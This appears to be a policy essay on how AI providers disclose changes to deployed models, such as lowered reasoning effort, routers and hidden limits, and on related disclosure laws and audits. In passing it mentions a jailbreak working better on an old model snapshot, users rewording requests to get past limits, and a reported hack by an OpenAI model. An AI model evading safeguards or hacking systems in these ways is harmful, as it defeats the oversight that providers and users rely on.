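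This result doesn't transfer directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. A student may feel that a professor who used AI to grade an essay has broken an expectation, but people who use ChatGPT already know it is AI. A closer comparison would be a company that admits to something its customers might consider a shortcut, such as lowering its model's default reasoning effort. Customers might well trust that company less than a competitor that did the same and kept quiet.

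Schilke and Reimann also found that people who used AI lost more trust when someone else exposed it than when they admitted it themselves. If a company would lose 10 points of trust by admitting something and 20 by being exposed, and it cared only about its reputation, it would do better to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure was below 50%. These numbers are invented, and real losses could be very different. By raising the chance of exposure, outside testing can make honesty more attractive even to a company with no other reason for it.

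There is less research on how users react to changes in a model. Huiqian Lai's 2026 study of the protest over OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o analyzed about 1,500 social media posts. Some people had built their work around the model, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai found that the loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest.

These users knew which model they had lost, so better disclosure alone would not have satisfied them. But the posts came from people who cared enough to write, and can't show how many other users were upset or whether they trusted OpenAI less afterward.

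### Whether more trust is the right aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that raising trust is the wrong goal, though companies and pollsters often treat low trust as a problem to fix. She thinks people should trust those people and institutions that are trustworthy, meaning honest, competent and reliable, and distrust all others. A general rise in trust could therefore be good or bad, depending on who is being trusted.

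A result from Gillespie and colleagues supports her. Among employees in organizations that used AI, those who trusted it more were less likely to check its output critically, even after controlling for other factors (a weight of −0.24). In the same survey, 42% of employees said they at least sometimes relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 31% said they at least sometimes made mistakes because of AI. These people might benefit from trusting AI a little less, so the 21% of Americans who trust AI's information most of the time may not be too few.

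O'Neill also doubted that transparency would restore trust by itself. She thought deception damaged trust more than secrecy did, and that institutions could publish huge amounts of information without giving people a practical way to judge it. The system card for Claude Fable 5, for example, disclosed the hidden limit but didn't help users recognize a weakened answer.

People still need evidence to place trust well, so her argument doesn't justify secrecy, but it does change which evidence matters most. A model's parameter count would help a researcher but would do little to help most customers decide whether to rely on an answer. A dated notice that the company had lowered the reasoning effort would be more useful to customers, because they could raise it again or check the work more carefully.

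## Practices and rules that could reduce distrust

A company can tell customers that it has lowered a model's reasoning effort without revealing anything important about how it built the model. Several other practices would also keep that information private, and some providers already follow them in part. New laws also require some disclosure, but American lawmakers wrote theirs mainly to address dangerous models, not changes to a chatbot.

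### Snapshots and change logs

OpenAI normally gives customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, so they have time to test a replacement. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model name. For the provider, the main cost of keeping an old model available is hardware. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each fills about 1,000 gigabytes, so keeping it ready takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even if hardly anyone uses it. Old models also keep their weaknesses. OpenAI kept GPT-4's March 2023 version available until 2026, although a popular jailbreak worked much better on it than on the June version.

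A provider can get around the promise by pointing an old name to a new model, as Google did with gemini-3.5-flash in October 2026. It can also change the router or safety classifiers around a fixed model, which Anthropic's promise allows. Providers may object that when they retire a model, many customers would rather get a slightly different answer than an error message. They could let each customer choose in advance.

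A change log should cover the whole served system, including default effort, routers, safeguards and the harness. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone can compare versions, and a provider could do something similar for these other parts. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, a log entry could have given the date, the old and new settings, the small loss in quality Anthropic had measured, and instructions for switching back.

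Such an entry takes minutes to write, but a complete log is harder to keep because a provider may try out many changes on only some of its users. If ten changes are each turned on for only some users, there can be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the product. Users couldn't learn from a log which version they had, but they could from a code attached to each answer. OpenAI offered a limited form of such a code, called the system fingerprint, but has deprecated it.

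Companies can also write vague entries or list only improvements, which was enough to earn the change-log point in the 2025 transparency index. Some will object that parts of the log are trade secrets, the reason Anthropic gave when it declined to tell the index's team about its models' quantization.

### Notices and public tests

Anthropic now tells Fable 5 users when another model takes over, and labels each answer with the name of the model that wrote it. But people who see a notice can reword their request until it gets through, which is one reason Anthropic originally hid its limit on AI development.

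A company could avoid a rule about fallbacks by weakening a model's answers instead of switching to another model. Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable 5's answers by modifying the prompt or the model, so a label naming Fable 5 would still have been accurate. A useful rule would therefore have to cover deliberately weakened answers as well as switches between models.

Continuous public tests could catch some changes that a company hasn't noticed. Moonshot has released the tests it uses to check whether other companies host its Kimi models correctly, and a developer could run similar tests on its own service every day and publish the scores. Reliably detecting a five-point fall in score can take about 470 questions, asked both before and after the change. If each question cost 5 cents, a daily run would cost about $8,600 a year per model, a trivial amount for a large provider.

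False alarms are a bigger problem. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed, and each could start a new round of complaints. Providers could therefore fairly object to publishing every score without an explanation of chance variation. An outside group could keep the test questions private and send them from ordinary accounts, making it harder for a provider to recognize them and give them special treatment.

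### Postmortems, auditors and regulators

Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem on Claude Code gave the dates and causes of three changes, which users could compare with their own records. But a company decides which problems to write about and what to leave out. Anthropic did not say in the postmortem whether saving money influenced its decisions. A frank account can also embarrass a company or help someone sue it, so its lawyers may object.

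Outside auditors could check such an account against internal records. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Auditors need access to valuable secrets, so companies have a reason to restrict what auditors see. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also pick a lenient one or limit the questions the auditor investigates.

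Common standards would leave less room for this. California has adopted laws that set standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, and the governor's office calls them the first in the country. But President Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules and said that AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

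Companies can tell a government things in confidence that would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before issuing a joint statement about the discoveries on December 5, 2026, and are withholding their methods. Officials had met the companies on December 3 and repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

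When companies disclose information to a regulator in confidence, the public has to trust the government as well as the companies. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the Commerce Department's center for AI safety were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A company could also use a confidential disclosure as an excuse not to tell its customers.

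### What each practice would have done

In the table below, "prevented" means that customers who used the practice would have avoided the change, and "revealed" means that someone would have learned of it sooner. The last column assumes companies had to report deliberate changes privately. Postmortems have no column because they could have explained any of these episodes, but only afterward.

| Episode | Fixed snapshot | Full change log | Notice on affected answers | Daily public tests | Report to auditor or regulator |
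|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Prevented | Revealed | Neither | Neither | Revealed |
| Redirected Gemini names, 2025 and 2026 | Prevented | Revealed | Revealed | Possibly revealed | Revealed |
| Grok's edited prompt, May 2025 | Neither | Revealed, if automatic | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Azure's outdated software, August 2025 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Revealed | Neither |
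| Anthropic's server faults, August and September 2025 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Probably neither | Neither |
| Codex rerouting, February 2026 | Neither | Revealed | Revealed | Neither | Revealed |
| Claude Code's lower effort, March 2026 | Neither | Revealed | Neither | Possibly revealed | Revealed |
| Claude Code's caching bug, March and April 2026 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
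| Fable 5's hidden limit, June 2026 | Neither | Revealed | Revealed | Neither | Revealed |

A change log would have shown that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, but not that the new version flattered people, because OpenAI didn't know that yet. Grok's log would have had to copy the live prompt automatically, because someone who skips the required review is unlikely to log the change. Anthropic could have disclosed its Fable 5 policy in a log, as it did in the system card, but users would have needed a notice to know which answers Anthropic had weakened.

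None of these practices would have done much about Anthropic's server faults or the caching bug, which the company investigated only because users complained. Providers could make complaints more useful by letting users report a bad answer together with the version and settings that produced it.

### Objections to full notice

People who object to notices have a good point that revealing a safeguard's exact rules would help misuse. If a company published what triggers its biology classifier, some people would use that to avoid it. Telling a biologist that a weaker model answered reveals much less. Someone could still find the boundary by trying many requests, but providers can watch for that and suspend the account. Anthropic already accepts this risk for biology and cybersecurity.

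Competitors would also learn little from most notices. Knowing that Claude Code now uses medium effort by default would not help OpenAI build a better model. The design of a router or a compression method could be more useful to a competitor, but a notice doesn't have to include it. A company could disclose that it has compressed a model further and report how its test scores changed, without describing the method.

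The objection about trivia is harder to answer. If a provider announced every small software update, most people would stop reading the notices and might miss an important one. A provider could instead notify users directly only when an update changes clearly more answers than random variation would. The difference that Chen and colleagues found between GPT-3.5's March and June versions would easily have met that threshold. Smaller changes could go in a searchable log, which would still need to include those that seem harmless, as Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code did at first.

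The usual answer to all these objections is tiered disclosure, or giving different people different amounts of detail. Everyone gets a short, dated notice. Business customers also get advance warning, version names and test results. Auditors and regulators can see the router's rules, the safeguards' thresholds and the training data, but must keep them confidential. A company could also publish some facts after a delay, such as a model's size when it retires the model.

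Tiered disclosure works only if the people with private access look at what they receive and can act on it. Companies will also want to put embarrassing facts in the confidential tier along with the dangerous ones. California's SB 53 limits this. A company that removes information from a safety document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full version for five years.

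### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their general-purpose models and keep the documentation up to date. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risks. A company can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that it is complying, and Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what signatories must do. The code's *Model Documentation Form* also specifies who may see each answer:

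| Information | EU's AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General type of architecture | Short description | Short description | Short description |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | Size band | Size band |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
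| Training method | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Evidence of the model's authenticity | Yes, where available | Yes, where available | Nothing |

The form has no column for the public. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information, although OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count, data size and compute in 2020. Even companies building on a model are given only a broad range for its size, and the top range, "more than 1 trillion parameters", covers both 1.1 trillion and 10 trillion. The evidence of authenticity can include a digital fingerprint of the model, which could help customers check what they are getting, but only authorities receive it.

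The AI Office doesn't receive the form automatically either. It has to ask for particular items, explain why, and limit its request to what it strictly needs. The documentation could therefore stay in a company's files for years without anyone outside reading it.

Signatories must update the form when the information in it changes, and keep old versions until 10 years after the model's release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main pre-training. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o further today with a new reward signal, it might have to revise its description of the training method, but would not have to document a new model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation of the law.

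Lowering a model's default effort would probably not require a company to update the form, which has no field for default effort, routers or system prompts. A hidden limit might belong under "intended uses", but a company can complete that field by listing what the model is for, without listing the model's restrictions.

Companies that build on a model can also ask its developer for any further information they need to understand what the model can and can't do, and a signatory must normally answer within 14 days. They could ask whether a default or router had changed, for example, though the developer could still withhold trade secrets. Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have this right.

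The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties for new models since August 2026. For models released before August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to the timetable in Hill (2025), *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 320 times as many as GPT-3. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a report when it releases a new model above this threshold or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which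 outside evaluators took part. The report doesn't have to include the model's size, architecture or training data, and a system card can serve as the report.

Large developers decide for themselves what counts as a substantial modification, but they must explain how they decide in their published safety frameworks. A company could count a new router or a lower default effort setting as substantial, but it has little reason to, because the framework is about catastrophic risk. A change that made a model worse at programming could even reduce that risk.

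Anthropic's hidden limit in Fable 5 was arguably a general restriction on use, which SB 53 would require the launch report to disclose. Anthropic described the limit in the system card, so it would have complied even though users couldn't see when the limit applied. If Anthropic had added the limit a month after launch, it would have needed a new report only if it considered the change a substantial modification.

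The law also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about how they follow their own frameworks. The ban would not normally cover a false statement about whether a chatbot had become worse at writing code, though other consumer laws might.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These are mostly events that cause death, injury or enormous damage, so ordinary faults in a service don't qualify. The law also didn't cover a more serious event, a hack by an OpenAI model, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Pho reported that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

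Large developers also send California confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, supports the state's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims, but recommends stronger outside evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. Two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

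By January 1, 2027, a state department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. They often can't now, because companies keep their training compute secret.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk. The act requires developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less than in California. But lawmakers rewrote the act to match California's law more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it probably won't cover a changed default, router or hidden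 limit either. That could change, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Auditors will therefore probably look at defaults and routers only where they affect safety. They could examine a hidden limit if the company treats it as a safeguard. But an annual audit could easily miss a short-lived change, such as the April 2025 GPT-4o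 update, which OpenAI began reversing within days.

### The White House accord

The six companies that have agreed to hire auditors did so in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The accord has four parts: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives their reports. The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for the board committee to meet by then.

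All of this is voluntary, and Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. According to Mascellino, the controls are meant to monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. None of the accord's four parts requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

Lowering a model's default effort or making an ordinary change to a router would not trigger any duty under the accord. A company that considered a hidden limit a safety control might ask its auditor to check it. The auditor could then tell the board that the limit was working as intended, while the users whose answers it weakened still didn't know it existed.
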